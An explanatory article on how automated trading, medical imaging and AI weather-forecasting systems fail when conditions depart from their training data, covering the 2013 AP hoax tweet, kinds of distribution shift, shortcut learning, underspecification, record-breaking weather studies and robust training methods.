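# How automated decision systems fail when events depart from their training data

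## What it means for events to depart from the training data

An automated decision system is a computer program, or a machine controlled by one, that chooses an action and carries it out without waiting for a person. Such systems trade shares, steer aircraft, reorder stock for shops and drive taxis. Engineers either write the system's rule or fit it to past data, and in both cases they check it against circumstances they already know about. This works as long as new circumstances resemble the old ones. When they don't, the system can keep acting, often very fast, on a rule that no longer holds.

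### The false report of 23 April 2013

At 13:07:50 New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a large US news agency, to falsely report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The US Justice Department later charged members of a group called the Syrian Electronic Army over this and other intrusions. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of thirty large US companies, fell about 143 points, or 1 per cent, from 14,697 to 14,554, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). A broader index, the S&P 500, lost $136.5 billion in value, according to a Reuters estimate cited by the Californian broadcaster KQED. This was a paper loss, calculated by multiplying the fall in price across all the shares in the index. Investors sold shares worth far less than that, although the Press Herald, a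 newspaper in Maine, described them as "unloading $134 billion worth".

At 13:10:02 an AP writer, Sam Hananel, told followers to ignore the message. Prices began to rise at about that moment, and the Dow had recovered all its losses by 13:18, according to Shine's *Computers on autopilot trading rattle Dow Jones*.

Programs that turned news into trades existed, but nobody has publicly established whether one of them read this particular tweet and sold. Gandel (2013) explains in *Tweet Retreat* that a news service tagged the words in an article and scored each one as good or bad news, and a trading program added up the scores. Irene Aldridge, a consultant on algorithmic trading, told the Press Herald that most such programs counted positive and negative words without any filter.

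*Hoax Shows Growth in Algorithmic Trading* (Rogow, 2013) states as fact that the selling was started by a program that looked for keyword combinations such as "explosion" and "White House", and that faster firms' programs then followed the price down. But it reports that regulators had failed to identify any firm running such a program, and its case rests on the opinions of programmers and traders. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, had timings, and told Gandel that the first high-frequency firms (companies whose programs trade within thousandths of a second or less) reacted 15 seconds after the tweet. A fast program that had read the tweet would have reacted within milliseconds, so Hunsader thinks that people made the first trades and that the programs joined in once prices moved. His account seems better supported, but it isn't conclusive, because a small firm with slow,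 cheap software might also have taken 15 seconds.

The CFTC (2013), the US regulator of futures markets, discussed the episode with its technology advisers a week later, and their remarks mostly support Hunsader. Larry Tabb, a market analyst, said that few firms were trading on news from Twitter yet, and that the same news on a paid Dow Jones feed would have had a much more severe effect.

The firmest evidence of what fast programs did comes from Canada. Baldauf and Mollner (2016), in *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck*, obtained a record of every trade on the Toronto Stock Exchange that day, in most cases with the names of the brokerages on both sides. They ranked the brokerages by speed, using that morning's trades, and then looked at whose standing offers other traders accepted after the tweet. In the first seconds, traders lost money if their offers were accepted at the old price. The fast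 brokerages' clients withdrew theirs in time, so a faster brokerage took the losing side of about 12 fewer lots a second than a slower one (a lot is usually 100 shares). The faster brokerage then posted new offers at the updated price and traded about 46 more lots a second there than the slower one, at a profit. Speed therefore decided who lost money, but the records don't show whether a given program had reacted to the tweet or to the first falling prices.

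In *Meltdown Moments*, Chilton (2013), a CFTC commissioner, thought it likely that high-frequency traders had made money as prices fell and again as they recovered, but this was an official's guess, not a finding. Karppi and Crawford (2016) are more careful in *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*. They say causal claims are difficult because the event was so fast and the programs so secret.

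### Learned and hand-written systems

One way to build a news-scoring program is for an engineer to write down the scores, such as minus five for "explosion", minus three for "injured" and plus four for "record profit", with an instruction to sell when the total drops below minus seven. The engineer then tests the program on the kinds of headlines it will probably face, such as company results, interest-rate decisions and terrorist attacks. This is a hand-written system, meaning that engineers wrote its rule and tested it against conditions they foresaw. Every hand-written system rests on design assumptions, the conditions that engineers took to hold when they wrote and tested it. One design assumption here is that messages from AP's account come from AP.

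The other way is to collect, say, 100,000 old headlines and a record of what share prices did in the minute after each. The scores start out arbitrary. A fitting program uses them to predict the price move for every headline, compares the predictions with the real moves, and adjusts each score to reduce the average error. It repeats this until the error stops falling. The minus five for "explosion" came from these examples, which engineers call the training data, rather than from a person's choice. A learned system is one whose rule was fitted to data in this way. Large modern ones have billions of adjustable numbers, compared with a few thousand here, but the procedure is broadly the same.

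The learned program also contains the assumption about AP, but it is harder to find there because nobody wrote it down. If AP's headlines were accurate throughout the 100,000 examples, nothing in the fitting would have led the program to discount them. Both programs depend on the future resembling the data the engineers used to fit or test them.

Several of the best-known failures of this sort involved no machine learning, and many flight computers and trading programs are hand-written. The program that Rogow blames for the 2013 crash, if it existed, was probably of a type nearly ten years old, and a programmer told Rogow that any computer science graduate could have written it in less than a day. The boundary between hand-written and trained systems is also less clear in practice than in the definitions. Trading firms routinely back-test hand-written rules by running them on recorded prices,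 then adjust the numbers in the rules until the results look good, which effectively fits the rules to the data.

### Kinds of distribution shift

In statistics, a distribution describes how often each kind of case occurs. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the data that engineers used to train or test a system and that of the data the system receives in use. For example, a commuter who learns in August that the drive to the office takes twenty minutes encounters a distribution shift in September, when schools are open and the same drive at the same time of day takes longer.

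A distribution of cases consists of how often each input occurs and which answer is right for a given input, and either can change. In an input shift (technically, covariate shift), the inputs change but the relation between inputs and right answers stays the same. For example, a supermarket till might use a camera to identify fruit, with a model trained on photographs from the summer. In winter, customers buy far more oranges and far fewer peaches, but the right label for a picture of an orange is still "orange".

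In a relation shift (technically, concept drift), the same input now calls for a different answer. A French driver in England sees roads that look much like those at home but has to drive on the other side. In a well-known real case, Google built a model that predicted flu outbreaks from what people searched for. It worked well at first, but by 2013 the same searches no longer went with the same amount of illness, and the model was overpredicting flu by a factor of two. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, attributes the failure to changes in how people searched, which Google had partly caused by altering its own product.

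Endogenous shift is distribution shift caused by the automated systems' own actions. It is defined by its cause, so it may change the inputs, the relation between inputs and outcomes, or both. When a navigation app directs thousands of drivers down a quiet side street, the added traffic makes the app's record of past travel times out of date. Share trading is prone to this kind of shift because one program's selling lowers the price, which prompts other programs to sell. Accounts of the crash of 6 May 2010 describe such a loop.

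The kind of shift depends partly on how much information the system takes in, as the false AP tweet shows. CSET describes the tweet as a reliable signal that suddenly became unreliable. For a program that used only the words and the account name, this was a relation shift, because the correct response to the same text changed from selling to doing nothing. But Rogow reports that some firms' programs also checked where a tweet came from, whether other verified sources confirmed it and how the wider market was moving. Those programs stopped trading automatically when nothing confirmed the AP message. For them the tweet was an input shift, because an alarming but unconfirmed report was unusual, while the correct response to such a report had not changed.

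### What ordinary testing measures

The cost of a shift can be written as a sum:

error in use = error on the training distribution + (error in use − error on the training distribution)

This equation is true by definition, since the error on the training distribution cancels out. It is useful because the bracket isolates the difference between the error on the new distribution and the error on the training distribution. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) calls this difference the price of changing distributions.

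In ordinary testing, engineers set aside some of their examples at random before fitting a system, then count how often the system gets them wrong. Because these examples come from the same source as the training data, the count estimates the error on the training distribution. Setting aside more examples makes that estimate more precise but doesn't show how much the error will change when events depart from the training data.

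Suppose the fruit camera misidentifies 1 per cent of peaches and 10 per cent of oranges. In summer, when nine fruits in ten are peaches, its error rate is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 per cent, and a test on summer photographs will give that figure whether it uses a thousand photographs or a million. In winter the proportions reverse and the error rate rises by 7.2 percentage points to 9.1 per cent, although the camera is no worse at identifying oranges than before. A relation shift can increase the error rate far more. The error rate of the rule "keep right" rises from zero in France to 100 per cent in England.

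For a hand-written system, the conditions in the engineers' tests take the place of the training distribution, and the calculation is the same. Endogenous shift, which the system itself causes, is harder to test for. A back-test runs a trading program on recorded prices, which do not respond to the program's orders as live prices would, so it leaves out the program's own effect on prices.

Can anyone say how large the bracket will be before it is too late? Not without an assumption about the new conditions. Zhao points out that a rule can be perfect on every training example and arbitrary everywhere else. What theory offers is a limit, which Zhao takes from Shai Ben-David and colleagues and which holds for systems that sort cases into two classes:

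error in use ≤ error on the training distribution + discrepancy + shared error

Any two rules of the type in question may disagree more often on the training inputs than on the new ones, or less often. The discrepancy is the largest such difference that any pair produces. Engineers can estimate it without knowing the right answers for the new inputs. The shared error is the lowest total error, over both sets of conditions, that any single rule of that type achieves. It is large when the same input needs different answers before and after the change, because no single rule then does well in both conditions. Measuring it requires right answers from the new conditions, which usually arrive late. Engineers can therefore watch for input shift, at least in principle, but a relation shift can leave the inputs looking normal.

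### Rare events, absent events and software faults

People often describe any surprising failure of an automated system as an event outside its training data. Three different problems go under that description.

An event may appear in the training data, but only rarely. Driving records from Minnesota, for example, contain a few cases of black ice. If an event makes up one case in 10,000 and the system fails at it every time, those failures add only a hundredth of a percentage point to the average error, so handling the event correctly would barely reduce the error that training minimizes. A test on 5,000 random cases has about a 61 per cent chance of containing no such event. These failures do not require a distribution shift, because rare events still occur when conditions stay the same. More examples of the event would help.

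Driving records from Singapore contain no black ice, and collecting more of them will not change that. Two driving rules that produce the same actions on all of those records may produce opposite actions on an icy bridge. Engineers need data from somewhere else, or a system that stops when an input is unlike anything in its training data.

A software fault is a failure of code to do what its programmers intended, and it can occur on an ordinary day. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost about $460 million in 45 minutes through an error in its trading algorithm. The sociologist Christian Borch mentions this case alongside the false tweet, but the two are different kinds of failure. The algorithms that reacted to the tweet in 2013 did what their designers had built them to do, as Privacy International's *False tweet sparks market crash via automated trading* points out, so debugging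 them would have found no error.

It is less clear whether the tweet was the kind of event that is rare in the training data or absent from it. Michael Gorham, who had spent 18 years at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, told the CFTC meeting that in those days a false rumour of the president's assassination went round a couple of times a year. False news from the account of an agency that was hardly ever wrong was much rarer, and a program fitted to AP's past headlines may well have had no example of it.

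### How much time people have

The obvious safeguard against these failures is to keep a human in the loop, which means that a person must approve an action, or has time to stop it, before it takes effect. Whether that is possible depends first on how much time the person has to respond.

People take about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light comes on, the simplest laboratory test of reaction time. Drivers are slower because they must recognise what is in front of them and move a foot. Marc Green's 2000 review of braking studies put the average at 0.7 seconds or slightly more for drivers who know the signal is coming, and about 1.5 seconds when something unexpectedly enters their path. These figures don't include the time needed to work out whether a strange situation is what it seems.

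| Setting | Time available | What a person can do in it |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic trading | Microseconds to milliseconds | Nothing. A program that acts once a millisecond has acted 250 times before a finger moves |
| Flight control | Fractions of a second | Respond after the aircraft has already moved |
| Driving | Seconds | Brake or steer, if already watching the road |
| Stock ordering | Days or weeks | Question the order, telephone the supplier, cancel |

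These times are for single decisions, and the harm may build up more slowly. In 2013 individual trades took milliseconds, but the fall lasted a little over two minutes, long enough for an attentive person to become suspicious. The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, lists the clues: a stray capital letter, the president's first name where AP style would leave it out, and no confirmation from anyone else. But a trader who paused to check them risked selling after everybody else. Baldauf and Mollner counted the event's shortness as an advantage for their study, because a longer event would have given people more time to intervene and so made the algorithms' behaviour less typical.

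The exchanges also had automatic protections. A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far or too fast, and the Chicago exchange had several controls of this type. None of them stopped the fall. Bryan Durkin, who spoke for the exchange at the CFTC meeting, explained that its engineers had calibrated them for a big drop or a gap in prices. Instead, S&P 500 futures fell from 1573 to 1557 and recovered within five minutes, moving in small steps with plenty of buyers and sellers all the way down.

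## Why a system tuned to the past becomes brittle

The Chicago exchange's controls missed the fall of 23 April 2013 because engineers had calibrated them for a different kind of fall. A system is brittle if it performs well under expected conditions and much worse under slightly different ones. Engineers often make a system brittle through the same work that improves it. They test it against past cases and keep the changes that raise its score, but some of those changes raise the score by making the system depend more heavily on the past.

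### Shortcuts

A fitting program uses any cue that reduces error on the training data, whether or not the cue has a lasting connection to the right answer. A cue that predicts the answer in that data without such a connection is called a shortcut.

Cloudy patches on a chest X-ray have a lasting connection to pneumonia. The word "portable" in the corner of the film has no such connection, but it may predict pneumonia very well in one hospital's records, because hospitals often use portable scanners for patients too ill to leave their beds. The statistician Fokoué (2026) points out in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* that a program could reach 99 per cent accuracy on an X-ray benchmark by learning the marks that hospitals leave on films. Alex DeGrave and colleagues found in 2021 that programs for detecting Covid-19 in X-rays relied partly on such marks and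 did much worse on films from other hospitals.

Suppose that the patches give the right answer 80 per cent of the time in every hospital. The label is right 95 per cent of the time in the training hospital but only 20 per cent of the time in a second hospital, where staff use portable scanners mainly for routine check-ups. A fitting program that has to pick one cue picks the label, because it is more accurate on the training films. In the second hospital, the system's accuracy falls from 95 to 20 per cent, whereas the patches would have kept it at 80 per cent. Testing on more held-out films from the training hospital would only have confirmed the choice of the label.

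Giving the system both cues would not help here. If half the patients have pneumonia and the two cues err independently, the best rule weights each cue's vote by the logarithm of its odds of being right. The weights are ln(80/20) ≈ 1.4 for the patches and ln(95/5) ≈ 2.9 for the label. Because the label has the larger weight, the combined system always gives the same answer as the label alone.

Picking the label is reasonable on the available evidence. If a fraction q of the films in use come from hospitals like the second one, the label is right on 95 − 75q per cent of them, which beats 80 per cent as long as q is below one-fifth. But changed conditions seldom arrive as a small share of otherwise ordinary cases. Once the program moves to the second hospital, all its films come from there and q is 1.

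Including films from the second hospital in the training data would have exposed the shortcut. With equal numbers from each hospital, the label's accuracy would average 57.5 per cent, and the fitting program would pick the patches instead. Fokoué recommends invariant risk minimization, a more formal version of this idea that searches for a single rule that is the best available in every training environment. It can expose only shortcuts whose reliability differs between the environments in the data. Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz reported in 2020 that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well as this and other specialised methods on a range of image tests.

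Fokoué goes further and treats failure under distribution shift as fundamentally a failure to tell causes from correlations. That seems too broad. The fruit camera described earlier made more errors in winter because customers bought more of the fruit it had always recognised badly, not because it relied on a shortcut.

Hand-written rules can also acquire shortcuts when trading firms tune them by back-testing. A firm that tests a thousand versions and keeps the most profitable will probably choose one that did well partly by coincidence.

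### Protection placed where past trouble was

A system can also become brittle without learning anything. Engineers work within limits on money, weight and testing time, so they sensibly focus on the problems they expect. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle studied systems that design or natural selection has tuned for high output despite some hazard. They argue that such systems become efficient and robust to the uncertainties their design allows for, but hypersensitive to design flaws and unanticipated disturbances. They call this combination "highly optimized tolerance".

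A standard model of this brittleness is a forest where sparks land more often in some places than in others. A planner who wants as much timber as possible puts the firebreaks mostly where sparks are common. Most fires then stay small, but a spark in an unlikely place can burn a huge area. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013), a review, compares this to complex organisms, which withstand large changes in their surroundings but can die when a microscopic pathogen damages the mechanism that keeps them stable.

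A small calculation shows how the trade works. Suppose that 99 per cent of past events were of a common kind and 1 per cent of a rare kind, and that engineers have a fixed amount of protection to divide between the two. An event does damage of 1/r, where r is the share of protection against that kind of event, so halving the share doubles the damage. The expected loss per event is

0.99/r₁ + 0.01/r₂, where r₁ + r₂ = 1

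Adding a little protection against an event of probability p reduces the expected loss at a rate of p/r². At the best split, this rate is the same for both kinds of event, because otherwise the engineers could reduce the expected loss by moving some protection from one to the other. Each share is therefore proportional to the square root of the event's probability. The square roots are about 0.995 and 0.1, so the shares are about 0.91 and 0.09, and the expected loss is about 1.2, compared with 2.0 for an equal split.

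If conditions change and the two kinds of event become equally likely, the equal split still loses 2.0, while the tuned system loses about 6.0. The tuned system works as it did before, and each formerly rare event still does damage of about 11, but these events are now fifty times as common.

The tuned system outperforms the equal split until rare events make up about 9 per cent of the total, nine times their past frequency. But this assumes the engineers knew that the past frequency was 1 per cent. A record of 100 past events has about a 37 per cent chance of containing no rare ones, and engineers who relied on such a record would leave no protection against rare events. The formula then puts no limit on the damage.

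A planner can regain some of the safety while giving up little. Newman and Girvan (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, solved the forest model exactly and then made the planner risk-averse, so that large losses counted for more than their size. This made disastrously large fires far less likely. In the two-event case, a risk-averse planner can minimise the average squared loss, which makes the shares proportional to the cube roots of the probabilities.

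| Split of protection (common / rare) | Loss if events occur as before | Loss if both become equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned, 0.91 / 0.09 | 1.20 | 6.0 |
| Risk-averse, 0.82 / 0.18 | 1.26 | 3.4 |
| Equal, 0.50 / 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.0 |

The risk-averse planner loses about 5 per cent more in ordinary times and over 40 per cent less after the change. These figures depend on the assumption that damage is 1/r, which is only an illustration. Even without that assumption, small departures from the best split add very little damage. A planner can divide protection only among the events on the list, so an event that nobody thought of gets none, whatever the planner's attitude to risk.

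### Equal scores and different behaviour

When a system learns a shortcut, the wrong rule gets the better test score. Sometimes the test can't distinguish between rules at all. Two driving rules that differ only on ice would score the same in Singapore, where the roads don't ice over. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, named this problem underspecification, meaning that the training data and the test don't determine which of many rules the fitting program will produce.

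Chance often determines which rule a system learns. Training starts from random numbers, and different starting numbers lead to different rules. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and changed only the random numbers. On ordinary test photographs, the models were right about 76 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of roughly a tenth of a percentage point. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to about 20 per cent, and the models' scores varied more than ten times as much. An engineer who chose one of the 50 models by its ordinary test score would have left its performance on pixelated photographs to chance.

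Engineers can deal with this by testing models under the relevant condition before choosing one, in this case by pixelating some photographs. The learned system's safety then depends, like that of a hand-written system, on which conditions the engineers foresaw.

### Withholding the strongest storms

It is usually hard to know whether a failed system had seen similar events in its training data. In weather forecasting, researchers can remove one kind of event from the training data and test how the model handles it. These experiments show how well a learned rule carries over to something new, although the models only produce forecasts, and forecasters and officials decide whether to warn people or evacuate a coast.

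Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* FourCastNet is a learned model that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as its next input. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that it does not appear in the records.

The complete training set was ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather, from 1979 to 2015. The researchers then made a version without any sample in which air pressure in the tropics dropped below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this cut removed nearly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 on the five-step hurricane scale. It also removed a quarter of the data. To separate the effect of losing strong storms from the effect of having less data, they made a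 control set by dropping a quarter of the samples at random while keeping every strong storm. Two further sets lacked strong storms only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. They trained five models on each of the five sets, starting each model from different random numbers, and tested all 25 on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

Hurricane Lee, in September 2023, shows the result most clearly. Its winds rose by 85 miles an hour within a day. Models with strong storms in their training data forecast this fairly well, though about a day late, and nearly all of their 255 forecasts reached Category 5. Models trained without strong storms forecast that Lee would weaken at once and then slowly recover. None of their forecasts took its pressure below 980 hectopascals in five days, a level barely past the limit of their tropical training data.

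The pattern held across all 20 storms. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, the models trained without strong storms weakened it towards the intensities in their training data. A few of their forecasts reached Category 5 pressures, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break down. The control models did about as well as those trained on the complete data, so a shortage of samples did not cause the failure.

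A forecaster could not have spotted the error from the output, which showed a plausible Category 3 storm on roughly the right track. The usual scores did not reveal it either, because models trained with and without strong storms did about equally well on global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 storms. As in underspecification, an ordinary test could not separate the models, but here they differed because of their training data and not only by chance.

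The models trained without strong storms from just one ocean did much better. They forecast that every test storm in that ocean would intensify, and the models trained without strong western Pacific storms matched the fully trained ones on 3 of 13 storms there. Sun and colleagues found this surprising because the input implicitly encodes location on the globe.

The models could generalize from strong tropical cyclones in another ocean, but not from winter storms outside the tropics. All the models had trained on many of these winter storms, which often have pressures as low as a Category 5 cyclone's. But temperature contrasts between air masses drive winter storms, while heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, so the relationship between wind and pressure differs between the two types.

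The models seem to have failed more because their training data lacked strong storms than because they had not learned the physics. Sun and colleagues tested them against a balance of forces that holds in real cyclones, in which the inward push of the pressure difference matches the outward effects of the spin. Within about 200 kilometres of the storm's centre, the models with strong storms in their training data violated this balance about as badly as the others, but still forecast the storms far better.

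The experiment tested only one fairly old model, chosen partly because training it takes little compute. The researchers expect newer models to share the weakness, but the experiment did not test this. It also removed Categories 3 and 4 from the training data along with Category 5, so the model had to extrapolate from Category 2 storms to Category 5. A model trained on storms up to Category 4 might have managed the smaller extrapolation.

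### Record-breaking weather

Researchers can test newer models on record-breaking weather without retraining them. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three leading AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, a forecast that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts calculates from the equations of physics. The comparison uses every case in 2020 when a place on land broke its 1979–2017 record for that calendar month. Counting each grid square and time separately, there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

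The AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES across all weather, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking events at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts were loosely capped near the highest value in the training data. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

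Two studies from October 2026 dispute this, mainly on the grounds that the AI models were forecasting an average of possible outcomes. If there is a 90 per cent chance of 36°C tomorrow and a 10 per cent chance of 42°C, training that minimises squared error pushes a model towards the average, 36.6°C. That is the best forecast by that measure, but it is 5.4°C too low if the temperature reaches 42°C. A single run of a physics model simulates one possible day, so it sometimes shows 42°C. If researchers look only at days that set records, the averaging model will look bad, and worse the larger the record, even if the probabilities behind its average are exactly right.

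The fairer comparison uses an ensemble, a set of perhaps 50 forecasts that together give the odds of different outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based one on heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, the AI ensembles' probabilities for record heat scored 21 and 24 per cent better than the physics ensemble's. Depending on how far ahead the forecasts looked, 39 to 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for the better AI ensemble.

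A standard statistical correction closed part of that gap by reducing the physics ensemble's misses to 9 to 16 per cent, though the AI ensembles kept their lead on the overall probability scores. The AI ensembles' advantage also depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. It became inconsistent when ERA5 was used instead of the European Centre's own analysis. It returned, but was smaller, when the forecasts were checked against 5,778 weather stations, with about half the station records lying above every AI forecast, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physics ensemble.

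*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI ensembles with the same physics-based one on events further past the old record. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18 to 34 per cent better on heat at the record itself, and 55 to 62 per cent better at a threshold two standard deviations beyond it. These scores are weak evidence against a ceiling, because only 28 cases passed the higher threshold and most of the gain came from fewer false alarms. On those 28 cases, the error of one AI ensemble, WeatherNext 2, was about 18 per cent larger than the physics ensemble's. The results for wind were mixed. When the researchers repeated a version of the earlier comparison, changing only the dataset used as truth reversed the ranking for temperature, but the AI models still did worse on record winds.

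So the evidence no longer supports a general claim that AI models fail on record heat. It doesn't show that they can extrapolate either, and Wessel and colleagues say their results leave that possibility open. As Van Velthoven and colleagues note, weather that breaks the record in one place may resemble weather from another place in the training data. This would reconcile the heat results with the storm experiment, in which models handled storms that were new to one ocean but failed on storms that were new to the whole training set.

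The rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024 fits this reading. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60 millimetres fell in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 kilometres wide. The most in the training data for that area was 33 millimetres. Two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing right but forecast less than 33 millimetres. The training data contained many storms of the same type, with as much rain or more, elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. The paper's analysis suggests that the successful models had learned from those storms, which it calls translocation, and it found no evidence that they had extrapolated from weaker rain. The researchers did not retrain the models without the similar storms because doing so was too expensive, so the case is less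 conclusive than the cyclone experiment.

AI weather models still struggle to forecast the strength of tropical cyclones. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the best AI ensemble predicted the position of about 90 per cent of 41 storms from 2025 better than the physics-based ensemble did, but still forecast peak winds that were too low. This fits the idea that models do best on conditions that are common in their training data, since a storm's path depends mostly on large-scale winds, which are not rare.

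The obvious response is to add rare events to the training data. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, published in August 2026, presents a model trained partly on a worldwide database of past cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of track, strength and size were as accurate as those that leading operational models made a day or more closer to the event. The improvement is consistent with the explanation that earlier models had too few examples of rare events, although the new model also differs from them in other ways.

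Training examples of storms that have never happened have to be invented. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They made small changes to its starting conditions in a weather model until the simulated storm turned west into the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The simulated storm's central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Hakim and Agrawal suggest using such storms as training data, which can help only if the weather model behaves realistically in conditions that nobody has observed.

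### Accuracy on the line

Systems with the best ordinary test scores usually also do best under new conditions, so tuning to the past does not always make a system brittle. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), John Miller and colleagues plotted the accuracy of a wide range of models on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data, including everyday photographs, satellite images and pictures from wildlife cameras. In most tests the points lay close to a rising straight line, regardless of the model's design, the amount of training data or the length of training. An engineer choosing between two models without knowing anything about the coming shift should therefore normally take the one with the better score on familiar data.

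The line shows how the models rank, not how much accuracy they lose under the shift. Every model on it may lose accuracy, so a high rank does not make a model safe.

Miller and colleagues also reported weaker correlations between ordinary scores and scores after a shift, such as on some artificially corrupted images and on tissue slides from different hospitals. In 2023 Damien Teney and colleagues found real datasets in which models with better ordinary scores did worse after the shift. They argued that earlier studies could miss such cases by comparing too narrow a selection of models. In 2024 Amartya Sanyal and colleagues showed that the correlation can become negative when the training data contains wrong labels and irrelevant features that a model can use to memorise those labels.

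These exceptions fit the X-ray example. A model that gets better at seeing patches on lungs improves in both hospitals and moves up the line, while one that gets better at reading the label improves in the first hospital and gets worse in the second. The result in the second hospital depends on where the last few points of accuracy come from, and the score alone is not enough to determine that.

In the weather studies, accuracy in ordinary conditions does not always predict accuracy in record ones. The AI ensembles that lead on ordinary temperature forecasts also lead on record heat. But two of the ensembles that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested were nearly 20 per cent worse than the physics-based one on ordinary wind two days ahead, and better than it on record wind.

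*From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme exception, using synthetic data. Four small neural networks were trained to predict a number from six inputs, and the inputs were then moved about five standard deviations away. Although this was a pure input shift, the average squared error rose 48- to 316-fold. The network with the smallest error on familiar data, 2.54, had the largest after the shift, 805. This is weak evidence against the line, however, because each network had only ten training runs, and the results varied so much that the standard deviation for the 805 figure was 904. Few real shifts are this large, either.

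### Measuring fragility and paying to reduce it

Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, look inside a network for signs of fragility that engineers could detect before conditions change. For each class of picture, such as penguins or cheeseburgers, they record which connections between artificial neurons contribute heavily to the result, then measure how much these patterns differ between classes. In InceptionV3, a widely used image network, the average separation was 0.365 on ordinary photographs and 0.064 on stylised versions of the same kinds of object. Two other networks showed a similar drop. A network that had memorised random labels had almost no separation to begin with, about 0.01.

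This suggests that the network's internal categories become less distinct when conditions shift. The measure can diagnose this problem but not forecast it. Nobody has shown how much accuracy falls for a given loss of separation, and engineers need pictures from the new conditions to detect that loss.

Robust training tries to limit the damage in advance. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, work out what it can promise and what it costs. They begin with the distance d between the training distribution and the new one, which is the least average distance that data points would have to move to turn one into the other. For ordinary training they prove a limit of the form

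extra loss in use ≤ L × d + other terms

Here the extra loss is the loss above the best achievable in the new conditions, and L is the most the loss can rise per unit of distance. The other terms include the error from a limited sample. An example in the paper shows that the loss can grow in proportion to d.

One robust method, distributionally robust optimization, does not fit the training data alone. It considers every distribution within a chosen distance r of the training data and picks the rule whose worst result among them is least bad. For an r no larger than d, the limit becomes

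extra loss in use ≤ L × (d − r) + penalty(r) + other terms

Raising r protects the system against more of the shift, but it also increases the penalty, because a rule that must work under many possible conditions fits the actual ones less closely. If r is larger than the actual shift, the excess adds to the penalty without providing any useful protection.

In robust satisficing, the other method they study, engineers state how much loss they will accept in ordinary conditions. The method then finds the rule whose loss grows most slowly as conditions move away from the training data. The rate of that growth, k, is called the fragility measure. The limit is the same as for ordinary training, except that k replaces L and there is an added penalty for the accepted loss. k can be smaller if the engineers give up more ordinary performance, which is the same tradeoff the risk-averse planner made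 between common and rare events.

These formulas give only an upper limit on the loss, so a lower limit does not guarantee a lower loss. Someone also has to choose r or the acceptable loss before the shift happens, and Li and colleagues stress that no method can learn reliably when nothing is known about the shift. Their analysis favours distributionally robust optimization when engineers know roughly how large the shift will be but not its direction. Robust satisficing can do better when they know the direction but have badly underestimated the size.

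The paper applies its methods to a company that must stock several sites before demand rises by an uncertain amount. Under a robust plan, the company orders more in advance and relies less on emergency orders and transfers between sites. When advance stock is cheap and the company has greatly underestimated the rise, robust satisficing costs less in total than the other method. This advantage shrinks as advance stock becomes more expensive, and eventually reverses if the company has overestimated the rise and paid for goods that nobody buys.

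## The quantitative funds in August 2007

Share prices respond to the programs that trade on them. In August 2007 that response cost some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds between 5 and 30 per cent of their value within days. A hedge fund is a private investment fund that can borrow heavily and bet on falling prices. Almost all the funds that lost money that week were quantitative funds, which choose shares with statistical models.

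Because these funds keep their holdings secret, Khandani and Lo (2007) reconstructed the week in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* by running a simple strategy of the same general kind on real share prices.

### How a market-neutral fund made money

A market-neutral fund tries to profit from differences between shares, whatever the market does. Its model ranks hundreds or thousands of shares, mostly by patterns in their past returns and sometimes by company accounts. The fund buys shares from one end of the ranking and sells short an equal value from the other. Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later to return them, so the fund gains if their price falls. If every share falls by 2 per cent, the fund loses on the shares it bought and gains the same amount on the ones it shorted.

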